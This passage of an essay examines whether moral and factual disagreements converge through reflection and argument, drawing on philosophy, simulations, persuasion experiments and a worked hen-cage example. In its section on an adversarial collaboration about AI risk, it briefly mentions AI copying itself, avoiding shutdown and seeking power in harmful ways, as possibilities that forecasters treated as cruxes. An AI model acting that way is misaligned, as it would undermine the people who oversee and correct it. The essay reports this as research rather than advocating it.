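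Michael Smith, a realist, argued in 1994 that history gives grounds for optimism about moral agreement. People once disagreed about slavery, workers' rights, women's rights and democracy as stubbornly as they now disagree about other things, and moral argument helped to end those disagreements. Smith thinks the best explanation is that people were converging on "extremely unobvious a priori moral truths", truths we can discover by reasoning alone. Similarly, when physicists come to agree, we usually explain it by saying that they found out how things are. If Smith's explanation is right, fully rational people would converge on the remaining moral truths as well.

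Michael Huemer makes a similar argument from the spread of liberal values over many centuries. He says the simplest explanation of why people abolished slavery is that slavery was unjust. Derek Parfit argued that people have reasoned about morality without religious constraints for only a short time, so it is too early to give up hope of agreement.

Bernard Williams doubted the comparison with science. He accepted that people's moral views might converge, but thought it would be wrong to explain this by saying that moral facts had guided them. Hassan supports this doubt by listing ways people come to agree without good reasons. A speaker may win over an audience with skilful rhetoric or good looks, or people may agree because they are afraid to stand out. In an experiment Sherif published in 1936, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that seemed to move. Their individual reports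 of the movement were very different, but became more alike when they had to describe it in front of a group. Governments and conquerors have also forced moral change on people who were in no position to object.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives an example of such pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, or because countries that trade benefit from similar morals. People who grew up with modern values will tend to see any change towards those values as progress.

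These replies weaken Smith's argument without refuting it. Fear of standing out can explain why people join a majority, but not how opposition to slavery grew from a minority view into a common one. Some people may have changed their minds because of the reasons against slavery. Hassan concludes that realists need a detailed history of how people changed their minds, and cannot rely on the general trend.

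Even if reasons drove past moral changes, they may not have the same effect on how people treat chickens. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that much moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Chickens can't do any of those things, and people kill about 200 million of them a day.

There is also some evidence of radical disagreement. Some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North, and the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett traced the difference to a culture of honour, which permits harsh responses to small insults. Many settlers in the South were descended from herders, who were less likely to lose cattle if they had a reputation for violent revenge. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argue that this moral difference might survive ideal conditions, since neither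 side seems to be missing any facts. Tersman reports that realists can reply that most people on both sides fall short of ideal conditions because they have never examined their views systematically. The study shows that different ways of life can produce different moral attitudes, but it does not test whether reflection would remove the differences.

### Right answers without agreement

Some philosophers deny that moral truth requires eventual agreement. In *An Alternative to Relativism*, Davis defends a view he calls divergentism. On this view, moral beliefs can be true or false, and their truth is not relative to a culture or a set of standards. But two people could still disagree about them even if both had all the relevant information, neither had made an error in reasoning, and both knew this for certain. Davis suggests they might disagree in this way about whether the death penalty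 is wrong even if it deters crime, or whether it is wrong to eat animals that died instantly and painlessly.

A relativist could say that Nora and Paul are both right, each by their own standards. Davis says that at least one of them is wrong. He also argues that relativists need his view too, because people who share a set of standards can disagree about what those standards imply. Adding a second set of standards for each person to interpret the first would leave the same problem, since people can disagree about how to interpret the second set too.

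Davis's argument concerns theories on which moral claims can be true even though no moral facts exist independently of people. On these theories, moral truth depends partly on the rules that govern moral claims, such as the rule that a person's claims must be consistent. The rules refer to human responses or practices, for example to principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can follow these rules correctly and still reach different answers.

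If human responses and rules determine moral truth, and these allow both answers, it is hard to see what would make one answer true and the other false. Crispin Wright, who had defended a similar view at length, later abandoned it. Realists can more easily explain how one answer could still be wrong, because facts that are independent of us may also be beyond our ability to discover. Nobody may ever know how many hens were alive at noon on a particular day in 1750, but there was a definite number. In Aumann's terms, two ideal inquirers could have different priors about a moral question that has one correct answer. So even if Nora and Paul never agree, one of them may still be right.

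### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers usually reflect on moral premises by a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person begins with considered judgments, which she makes when she is calm and well informed and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one or the other until they fit. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she makes only small changes to her first judgments. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from other subjects, and may change any of her views.

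Critics of reflective equilibrium have long objected that people who start with different judgments will end with different ones. Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium, or even whether one person would always reach the same one. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, tested the objection with a computer model that Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun published in 2021.

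One of his examples concerns a runaway trolley that will kill five workmen unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. A person begins with three judgments: a judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages, the bystander may divert the trolley, and nobody may push a man in front of it to save the five. She then considers the principle that we must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. It fits the first and third judgments but conflicts with the second. The model scores each combination of judgments and principles, giving a weight of 0.55 to how well the two fit together, 0.35 to how much the principles explain with few assumptions, and 0.10 to how close the judgments stay to the original ones. With these weights, she accepts the principle and decides that the bystander may not divert the trolley.

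Freivogel used abstract sentences instead of real moral claims in his main simulations. He generated 13,000 sets of arguments built from seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points. He counted a result as a full equilibrium only if no other combination of principles and judgments scored higher and its principles implied all of its judgments and nothing else.

| What Freivogel measured | Result |
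|---|---|
| Starting points that led to a full equilibrium | 13,621 of 26,000 |
| Of those, starting points that led to only one | 10,440 (77 per cent) |
| Pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one | 2,444 |
| Of those, pairs that reached the same one | 648 (27 per cent) |
| Pairs of views that someone could combine without contradiction | 7 per cent before, 31 per cent after |

So reflection usually left two people with different views, but those views were more often compatible. Part of the rise from 7 to 31 per cent came from people becoming consistent with themselves. Freivogel classed a pair as incompatible if either person's starting judgments contradicted each other, and reflection removes such contradictions. But the views also became more alike sentence by sentence, with average similarity rising from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

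In a second set of simulations, Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each of 30 sets of arguments. Typically, 870 of the starting points for a set led to a full equilibrium, and these ended in only 22 different results. Reflection thus ruled out most combinations of views but no single claim, since every sentence in every set was accepted in some results and denied in others.

People agreed more when they cared more about having a simple and powerful theory. When Freivogel raised the weight on this to 0.55, 57 per cent of pairs could combine their final views. When he lowered it to 0.10 and put much more weight on the original judgments, only 23 per cent could. So Nora and Paul could reach different results because they disagree about how much a simple and powerful theory is worth.

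Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model, in which ten simulated people consider cases one at a time. Each person's rule consists of a central example and a limit on how much a case can differ from it and still count. Nora's central example of cruelty might be kicking a dog, and caging a hen would also count if it were similar enough. When a person's intuition about a case conflicts with her rule, she can change the central example or the limit, ignore the intuition, or postpone the case.

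When the ten people started with different rules, they ended with close to ten different equilibria. They agreed more if they started with the same rule, but having more intuitions led to more disagreement, because each conflict gave them another chance to choose differently. They reached few equilibria, and sometimes a single one, when they shared a starting rule, considered the cases in the same order, agreed on which features mattered most, had the same number of intuitions and tended to resolve conflicts in the same way. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to have so much in common.

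Their model may exaggerate the problem. Rawls's method lets people revise earlier judgments, but a simulated person never reconsiders a case once she has classified it, so an early choice limits all her later ones. A later study, *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024), tested four versions of Freivogel's model on a wide range of starting points. Each version performed well only in particular set-ups, and full equilibria were fairly rare in all of them, which is also a reason for caution about exact figures.

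People don't talk to each other in either model, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that talking would bring them to agreement much sooner. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that people who reach different equilibria should go back over their reasoning, find where it diverged, and ask who made the better choice there. If neither choice was better, he thinks both views may be equally justified. Nora and Paul would then still disagree about hens, but they would have a good reason to respect each other's position.

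### Free parameters and more capable advisers

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether, after AI far surpasses human abilities, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. They doubt this would happen, and they think people's agreement today is weak evidence that it would.

People agree that health and wealth are good partly because they are useful for almost any aim. Suppose one person thinks a good life consists of pleasure, and another thinks it consists of getting what one wants. Both will want to cure diseases. But with advanced enough technology, the first might favour constant bliss in which people want almost nothing, and the second might think that a poor life. Agreement can also depend on ignorance. In *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?*, Stein, Romeijn and Mäs (2025) simulated groups that reached a consensus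 with limited information when full information would have divided them. The members of these groups had conflicting interests, though, rather than different moral premises.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that people have hardly begun to reflect on morality. Two people who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles a small difference in direction will have taken them far apart. This comparison assumes that nothing draws them to the same place, which realists deny. In Freivogel's simulations, people ended up slightly closer together than they began, but seven sentences is very little to reflect on.

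Their main argument considers moral realism and then its denial. If realism is true, they think the correct moral view would probably strike most people as strange. If, as some philosophers hold, believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motivation to avoid it, people might avoid learning moral truths that would demand a lot of them, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If, as other philosophers hold, a person can believe an act is wrong without caring, people might all accept the truth and ignore it.

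This part of Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument is mostly about motivation, and they accept that people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs if realism is true. Nora and Paul would have converged in belief if both came to think that hens have moral status, even if Paul still voted to protect his income. But realism guarantees only that there is a moral truth to find, and reflection might not lead everyone to it.

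If moral realism is false, a view might count as correct for someone if she would hold it after ideal reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that reflection would then lead different people to different views, because ethics has many "free parameters", questions that consistency and factual knowledge leave open. Even two people who agree that only pleasure and suffering matter must decide which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. People who value several things must decide how to weigh them against each other. The method of reflection has free parameters too, such as how much weight to give to intuitions and how much to simplicity, a choice that made a large difference in Freivogel's model.

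An optimist could reply that moral reasoning is too hard for us. Nick Bostrom compares even the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Far more capable AI could correct people's factual mistakes, point out errors in their reasoning, and simulate millions of years of each person's reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect such advice to help, but not to produce general agreement. People would still start from different values, and might consult AI systems trained in different ways. Many would want advice only on how to pursue the values they already have, as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Others would care mainly about themselves. Even someone willing to listen might not follow the arguments, just as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC would not have understood why online privacy matters.

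Only the point about different starting values bears directly on where reflection leads. The others are reasons why people might not reflect, or might not act on the result. The argument about starting values also relies on a very demanding standard of agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill believe that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so people who differ slightly about what is valuable could want very different futures. If this is right, even a small disagreement matters a great deal, unless people can reach a future that suits them all by bargaining.

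Agreeing on a law about cages takes much less precision. Suppose anyone who gives a hen's suffering at least a hundredth of the weight of similar human suffering would judge a ban worth its cost. A person who gives it a tenth and a person who gives it a half disagree about a free parameter, but both will support the ban. Paul gives it no weight at all. He could agree with Nora about the law without accepting her figure, but he would have to accept that a hen's suffering counts for something.

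## What happens when people exchange arguments

The simulated people in the models of reflection never talked to each other. Experiments with real people can show how much talking helps, though each one recreates only some of the conditions the theorems assume. Some experiments give participants a common prior and pay them to be accurate, but don't let them speak. In others, participants argue about real political questions, but the researchers don't know how much the participants care about the truth.

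### Urns and bets

In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) gave 48 students a common prior and enough information to agree. The students worked in groups of six and bet on which of four equally likely urns the experimenters had picked. Each urn had two compartments of four balls. In the table, "mostly" means three balls out of four.

| Urn | First compartment | Second compartment | Group |
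|---|---|---|---|
| A | mostly green, the rest red | mostly white, the rest black | 1 |
| B | mostly red, the rest green | mostly black, the rest white | 1 |
| C | mostly green, the rest red | mostly black, the rest white | 2 |
| D | mostly red, the rest green | mostly white, the rest black | 2 |

The students only had to say whether the urn was in group 1 or group 2. Each first saw one ball from the first compartment, in private. This ball alone didn't help, because each group has one mostly green urn and one mostly red one. All six students then saw the same 14 further draws. In half the games, these draws all came from the second compartment.

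Suppose about three-quarters of those 14 balls are white, so the urn is almost certainly A or D. A student who privately saw a green ball should now have a credence of about 3/4 in group 1, and a student who saw a red ball about 1/4. Both started at 1/2, and the same public evidence moved their credences in opposite directions. The test kit with the doubtful labels had the same effect on Nora and Paul. But these students differ only in what they have seen, so they would agree if they learned which colours the others saw.

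The students could place up to nine bets on each group. The first bet on a group cost one point, the second two points, and so on, and each winning bet paid ten points. To earn as much as possible on average, a student with a credence of 0.65 in a group would place six bets on it, so the bets reveal credences. After the last draw, the experimenters showed everyone the total number of bets the six students had placed on each group so far, and let them bet once more. If the students had all reasoned well and known this about each other, the totals would have given them enough information to agree.

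Group members still disagreed in 9 of the 24 games, though only 16 of the 144 final decisions went against the majority's view. Practice didn't reduce these dissenting decisions, which rose from two across the groups' first games to nine across their third. Dissenting was usually a mistake, since the majority of bets had favoured the right group in 21 of the 24 games.

On average, the students gave their own earlier bets more than twice the weight of other people's. The students who reasoned worst, about a fifth of them, accounted for most of this. They had favoured one group after seeing a single ball, when they had no reason to, and they later gave their own bets more than ten times the weight of anyone else's. The rest gave their own bets about 50 per cent more weight, a difference that could be due to chance.

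Nobody had anything to gain from group 1 being right rather than group 2, so wishful thinking can't explain the result. Some distrust was reasonable, since a careful student should discount the others' bets a little if a fifth of the students reason badly. But she should also consider that she may be one of that fifth, and the students who most needed to consider this did not. In the other half of the games, the public draws came from both compartments, and disagreement faded as the theory predicts. The students accepted evidence they saw themselves but discounted evidence they had to infer from other people's choices. That is another reason for Nora and Paul to show each other their reports instead of only comparing conclusions.

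People can disagree even when they have seen the same evidence. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2023), in *Cognitive Ability and Perceived Disagreement in Learning*, put people in pairs and showed both partners the same 30 pieces of evidence about which of two urns they had. One urn held two orange balls and one purple, and the other held one orange and two purple, so each orange ball should double the odds of the first urn. After each piece of evidence, everyone stated their own credence and guessed their partner's. Partners disagreed even though they had a common prior and no private information, which should have ruled out disagreement. In some cases, more evidence made the disagreement worse.

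The partners disagreed because they responded differently to the evidence. Evdokimov and Garfagnini mention an earlier experiment with urns in which the correct credence was 0.97. People who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers gave 0.69 on average, and people who did badly gave 0.59. A typical question is what a widget costs if a mug and a widget together cost $2.30 and the mug costs $2 more than the widget. Many people say 30 cents, but the answer is 15 cents.

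In Evdokimov and Garfagnini's experiment, people also underestimated how much they disagreed with their partners, whether or not they had done well on the test. This matters for Aumann's argument because people can learn from a disagreement only if they know they have one.

In four studies reported in *Two to Tango* (Minson, Liberman and Ross, 2011), pairs of people estimated quantities, and each person gave too little weight to their partner's estimates, especially those far from their own. Ignoring a wild answer can be sensible, as Elga's restaurant bill shows, but these pairs had been ignoring something useful, since they became more accurate when they had to discuss the question and agree on a joint estimate.

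Hanson's theorem, that people with a common prior cannot publicly predict which way the other will disagree, has been tested less. Cowen and Hanson cite an unpublished 2004 experiment by Hanson and William Nelson as evidence that people in a laboratory do make such predictions, but they give no sample size or figures, so the experiment adds little to what anyone can observe in an ordinary argument.

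### Reading the same studies

In the best-known experiment on shared evidence about a political question, reading the same evidence seemed to drive people apart. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 undergraduates, half for the death penalty and half against. All read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other suggesting that it does not. Students on each side found the study that supported their own view more convincing, and afterwards they reported that their views had become more extreme.

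The experiment has two weaknesses. Every student read both studies, so there was no comparison group that had read only one or neither. The students also judged for themselves how much their views had changed, and someone who has just spent half an hour criticising the other side's study may feel surer than before even if their view hasn't changed.

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) reports experiments that avoid the first problem by deciding at random who receives which information. EGAP, a network of political scientists, puts their number at 23 in its profile *Alexander Coppock*. Coppock found that people on opposite sides of politics moved towards the information by about the same amount. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *Don't argue, just talk data*, he gives the example of telling people that free school lunches reduce the number of pupils who drop out. People who already liked the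 policy would like it more and people who opposed it would oppose it less, but the two groups would still disagree.

In *PIP conversation among critics*, the political scientist Diana Mutz asks whether this means the groups will never converge. If both always moved by the same amount, they never would. But Bayes' rule predicts roughly parallel movement only while neither side is close to certainty. The trial of hens in barns moved Paul from 0.2 to 0.5 and Nora from 0.6 to about 0.86, which narrowed the gap only from 40 points to 36. A second, equally good trial with the same result would take them to 0.80 and 0.96, and a third to 0.94 and 0.99. Someone who looked only at the first trial would mistake this convergence for parallel movement.

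So Coppock's results are compatible with eventual agreement on a factual question, provided that people keep seeing good evidence and interpreting it in the same way. They give less reason to expect agreement on policies, because support for a policy also depends on moral premises. The results count against the idea that people usually respond to unwelcome evidence by moving away from it. The models of rational polarization show that reasonable people can respond this way when they disagree about which way the evidence points, but most people in Coppock's experiments seem to have agreed about that.

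Some events look more like Lord, Ross and Lepper's result. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes two American polls from 2018. Christine Blasey Ford had accused Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee, of sexual assault, and both testified to the Senate on television. Before the hearing, 32 per cent of people believed Ford, 26 per cent believed Kavanaugh and 42 per cent were unsure. A few days later, 45 per cent believed Ford, 33 per cent believed Kavanaugh and 22 per cent were unsure. Among Democrats, 73 per cent believed Ford, and among Republicans, 74 per cent believed Kavanaugh.

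These polls don't contradict Coppock's experiments. Nobody assigned people at random to watch the hearing, and between the polls people also heard what politicians and commentators on their own side said about it. The source of a message may matter as much as its content. In *Endorsements vs. Information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) studied appeals to the public during the COVID-19 pandemic, including plain information and endorsements by leaders, experts or celebrities. They found some backlash as well as parallel persuasion. When two people contradict each other at a hearing, viewers must also decide whom to trust, and they may decide partly by what they already believed.

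### What earns a change of mind

Freeborn and colleagues studied which kinds of argument change people's minds. They used 3,051 discussions from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The discussions contain 293,297 comments by 34,911 people. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a badge called a delta.

A language model sorted the replies by ten strategies, such as conceding a point or appealing to authority, and the researchers estimated how well each strategy predicted a badge. A positive coefficient means that replies using the strategy were more likely to earn a badge, with the other measured features held constant. Conceding or compromising had the highest coefficient, at +0.86, followed by showing empathy, at +0.39. The coefficients were negative for using logic and evidence (−0.16), challenging the poster's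 assumptions (−0.37) and changing the subject (−0.48). Appeals to credibility made no clear difference.

This doesn't show that evidence puts people off. Concessions were not randomly assigned, and people may concede more to posters with moderate opinions, who may also be easier to persuade. The language model also counted any analogy or statistic as logic and evidence, however bad the argument was. Since this was the most common strategy, it probably included many weak replies along with the strong ones.

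Freeborn and colleagues suggest that conceding a point helps because it shows both people what they already agree on. The poster can then weigh the evidence without wondering whether the other person is reasonable. This fits Fogelin's view that people can argue only from a shared background. If Nora begins by granting that barns have problems of their own, such as injuries from pecking, Paul learns that she cares about the facts and that they agree on some of them.

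Posters may also award badges to people because they were kind. They would then have changed their minds, or said so, for a reason unrelated to whether they were wrong, which would not count as convergence. The figures fit both explanations. They also come from people who asked to have their minds changed, on a forum whose moderators insist on good faith. These posters are closer to honest truth-seekers than most people in a political argument, so the strategies might work less well elsewhere.

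### Arguing with a machine

Chatbots are useful for experiments on argument because they can tailor what they say to the beliefs of each of thousands of people. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A language model then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

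*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the conversations weaken these beliefs even when people think they are talking to a human. So people don't seem to listen only because they take a machine to be neutral. Much of the effect seems to come from the evidence, which is chosen to answer each person's own reasons. Many researchers had thought that people believe conspiracy theories because they want to, and that no evidence could change their minds.

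Chatbots also shift political attitudes, though these attitudes usually mix facts with values. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot argued against people's views in several styles. In one version, it asked questions meant to help people persuade themselves. The researchers checked that the facts and claims were the same in every version. On average, people moved towards the other side by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

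The difference between these results does not establish that arguments change factual beliefs more easily than moral ones. The two experiments used different people, questions and scales. The conspiracy theories were also mostly false, so there was a great deal of evidence against them, and there may be no comparable evidence against a political attitude. A fair comparison would have the same people discuss a factual claim and a moral premise that matter equally to them, with equally good arguments about each. For example, a chatbot might talk to Paul about whether hens are healthier in barns, and then about whether their suffering matters for its own sake. The researchers would also need to check whether changing his mind about the first question affected his view on the second.

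The experiments show that people who seem stubborn may simply never have been given a good answer to their own reasons. But neither experiment is really an exchange of arguments, because the chatbot argued for one side and didn't change its position, while Aumann's theorem is about two people who both learn.

### Citizens who deliberate

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them briefing material with the case for each side. The participants then discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator, question experts and politicians, and answer the same survey again. They don't have to reach a joint verdict, which reduces the pressure to conform.

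We can judge such an event by whether participants end up favouring the same policy, or by whether they come to agree on what the dispute is about, even if they still want different things. Political theorists call the second kind of agreement meta-agreement. We can illustrate a practical benefit of it with three voters and three policies: ban cages now, phase them out over ten years, or leave the law alone.

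| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | ban now | phase out | no change |
| Rita | phase out | no change | ban now |
| Paul | no change | ban now | phase out |

Nora and Paul both prefer an immediate ban to a phase-out. Nora and Rita both prefer a phase-out to no change. Rita and Paul both prefer no change to an immediate ban. Whichever option they choose, two of the three would prefer another option.

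The cycle comes from Paul's ranking. Nora and Rita see the policies as running from strict to lenient, and each likes a policy less the further it is from her favourite. Paul ranks the middle policy last, perhaps because he most wants to avoid ten years of uncertainty on his farm. If he came to see the dispute as they do, he would rank a phase-out second, and it would then beat both of the other policies, even though all three people would still have different favourites. Rankings that fit along one line in this way are called single-peaked, and when everyone's rankings fit along the same line, majority voting cannot produce a cycle.

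In a 2013 paper, Christian List, Fishkin and colleagues tested this with data from deliberative polls. After deliberating, participants' rankings came closer to fitting along one line. The change was larger on issues that had received less public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. This suggests that talking can help people see a dispute the same way even when they don't agree on the answer.

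Meta-agreement is much weaker than the agreement in Aumann's theorem, and it isn't always a sign of better thinking. Paul's worry about uncertainty may be a good reason that the others have overlooked. If he drops it only because everyone else is talking about strictness, the group votes more easily but loses a relevant consideration. But when people's moral premises differ, meta-agreement may be a more realistic aim than agreement on a conclusion.

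### Eight weeks on the risk from AI

Most experiments last an hour or a weekend, and the participants may know little about the subject. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a longer test, in which better-informed opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. The institute recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a permanent collapse, such as one that left fewer than a million people alive for at least a million years. The participants read, made forecasts and argued for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

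The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) and two experts on the subject. The other eleven participants, the concerned group, were all experts. The figures below are medians from 2023.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
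| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that surpasses people at nearly all economically relevant thinking | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups barely converged, and the small change in the concerned group's forecast wasn't all due to argument. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to give the risk more attention after the release of the language model GPT-4 in March 2023.

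Misunderstanding does not explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also agreed on some questions. Both expected very powerful AI within the century, and they gave similar chances of a very bad outcome over a thousand years. Such outcomes included existential catastrophe, but also AI halving the human population or making people's lives miserable. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium.

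The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The institute wanted questions that would have an answer by 2030. To see how it measured them, suppose a concerned participant has a credence of 25 per cent in a catastrophe. She thinks some reassuring event has a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her credence will fall to 6.2 per cent, and if not, it will rise to 29.7 per cent. The average, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, is still 25, as Reflection requires. The question is useful to her because the two answers would leave her with quite different credences.

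One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A yes would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, and a no would reassure the concerned group. But the institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. It adds that a single question could hardly do much more. If one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the disagreement would probably have been smaller already.

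Most of the cruxes mattered to only one group. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and whether AI systems would be observed seeking power in harmful ways. Research that answered one group's questions might therefore not change the other group's views.

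The institute traced much of the dispute to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought a sudden extinction very unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. It was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. These look like differences in priors and in standards of evidence. Nobody in either group needed an unusual moral premise to reach their forecast.

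Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to people with different priors, but the equal weight view might. Under that view, the participants should have moved much further if they regarded each other as epistemic peers. It seems they didn't, although they did treat some people's opinions as evidence. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI by 2030. The institute thinks the most likely explanation is that people expect those whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only for a good reason. They apparently didn't trust their opponents in the same way, much as Elga's Ann discounts Beth.

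The institute chose only 22 people, and chose them for the strength of their disagreement, so we can't infer from the result how often informed people fail to converge. The study also had no comparison group who spent the eight weeks reading alone. It does show that effort and mutual understanding may not be enough for agreement. Reports from scientists who have taken part in their own adversarial collaborations are slightly more hopeful. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers. Some of this last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds, which is progress even if nobody gave up a theory.

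Most of the forecasts about AI cannot be checked until 2030, but the institute's earlier tournament on existential risk, held in 2022, gives an early indication of how such forecasts have fared. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7 per cent to AI benchmark results that had since occurred. This is a reason to doubt that AI changes slowly, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction, since someone can be wrong about how soon a machine will pass a test and right about whether AI will kill everyone. The institute leaves open how much accuracy about 2030 should increase our trust in a person's forecast for 2100.

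Many of the sceptics thought even their own low estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance that AI kills 60 per cent of humanity in the same way as they would to a 25 per cent chance. On that view, the two groups could go on disagreeing about the probability and still support the same policy.

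## Separating facts from moral premises in a policy dispute

A forecast doesn't determine a policy by itself, because people must also decide how bad the outcome would be and what they would give up to make it less likely. Nora and Paul's dispute also mixes factual and moral questions. They argue about trials, egg prices and what people owe to animals, often all at once. Even if no trial would change either of their votes, they might argue about the trials for years without noticing. They can find out whether a trial would matter by writing down the factual and moral premises of their arguments separately.

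### Four kinds of premise

Nora's argument for the ban needs four kinds of premise:

1. Facts. A ban would cost people a certain amount, through dearer eggs and lower farm incomes, and would spare hens a certain amount of suffering.
2. A moral principle. The law ought to ban a practice if the ban would do at least as much good as harm.
3. A claim about who counts. What happens to hens matters for their own sake, as what happens to people does.
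4. Weights. Harm to a hen counts for some stated fraction of the same harm to a person.

Once Nora has filled in all four, her conclusion follows, and Paul can reject it only by rejecting at least one of them. He may think the ban will help hens less than she expects. He may think farmers have a right to run their farms as they like, in which case he rejects the principle and has no reason to add up the good and the harm. Or he may think hens count for very little or nothing.

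People often leave out the moral premises because they seem too obvious to mention. Pattanaik (2019) gives the example that it is good for people to be healthier, richer and better educated. Nearly everyone may accept this, but it is still a value judgment.

The factual premises need care too, because a vague one can hide a moral premise. "Apple juice is bad for you" could mean almost anything. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, imagines an opponent of apple juice who claims that drinking five gallons a year harms the human body. Scientists can investigate that claim whatever they think of apple juice, though Mazur warns that it is very hard to show that something has no effect at all.

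It can also be unclear whether a premise is factual or moral. If Paul gives hens a low weight because he thinks they feel pain less intensely than people do, his reason should go with the facts, because evidence could correct it. The weight should cover only how much he thinks a hen's pain matters compared with equally intense pain in a person.

### The ban in figures

All the figures in this example are invented. One unit of welfare is the benefit of being spared a day of moderate pain, or any benefit that matters as much to whoever receives it. Under a ban on cages, people would lose 10 million units and hens would gain between 20 and 40 million.

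Suppose Nora and Paul both accept the principle that a ban is right if it does at least as much good as harm. If w is the weight a person gives to a unit of hen welfare, she supports the ban when:

w × hens' gain ≥ 10 million, or w ≥ 10 million ÷ hens' gain

w must be at least 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 on the low estimate and at least 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 on the high estimate.

| Weight of a hen unit | Worth of the hens' gain, low estimate | Worth of the hens' gain, high estimate | Verdict on the ban |
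|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | opposes |
| 0.1 | 2 million | 4 million | opposes |
| 0.3 | 6 million | 12 million | supports if hens gain at least 33.3 million |
| 0.4 | 8 million | 16 million | supports if hens gain at least 25 million |
| 0.6 | 12 million | 24 million | supports |

Under either estimate, people whose weight is 0.5 or more support the ban and people whose weight is below 0.25 oppose it. Better facts about how much hens would gain can change only the verdicts of people in between.

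Two people can disagree about a policy even if their moral premises are identical. Suppose Nora and Paul both give the gain from a ban a weight of 0.4 and think it will be either 20 or 40 million. Nora's credence in the higher figure is 0.6, so she expects a gain of 32 million, which is worth 12.8 million to her. Paul's credence is 0.2, so he expects 24 million, which is worth 9.6 million to him. She votes for the ban and he votes against it. One good trial could end their disagreement, since Paul will support the ban once his credence reaches 0.25.

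If Nora's weight is 0.6 and Paul's is 0.1, the same trial would not change their votes. If it showed beyond doubt that hens would gain exactly 30 million units, everyone with a weight of at least a third would support the ban and everyone else would oppose it. Nora would therefore still support the ban, and Paul would still oppose it.

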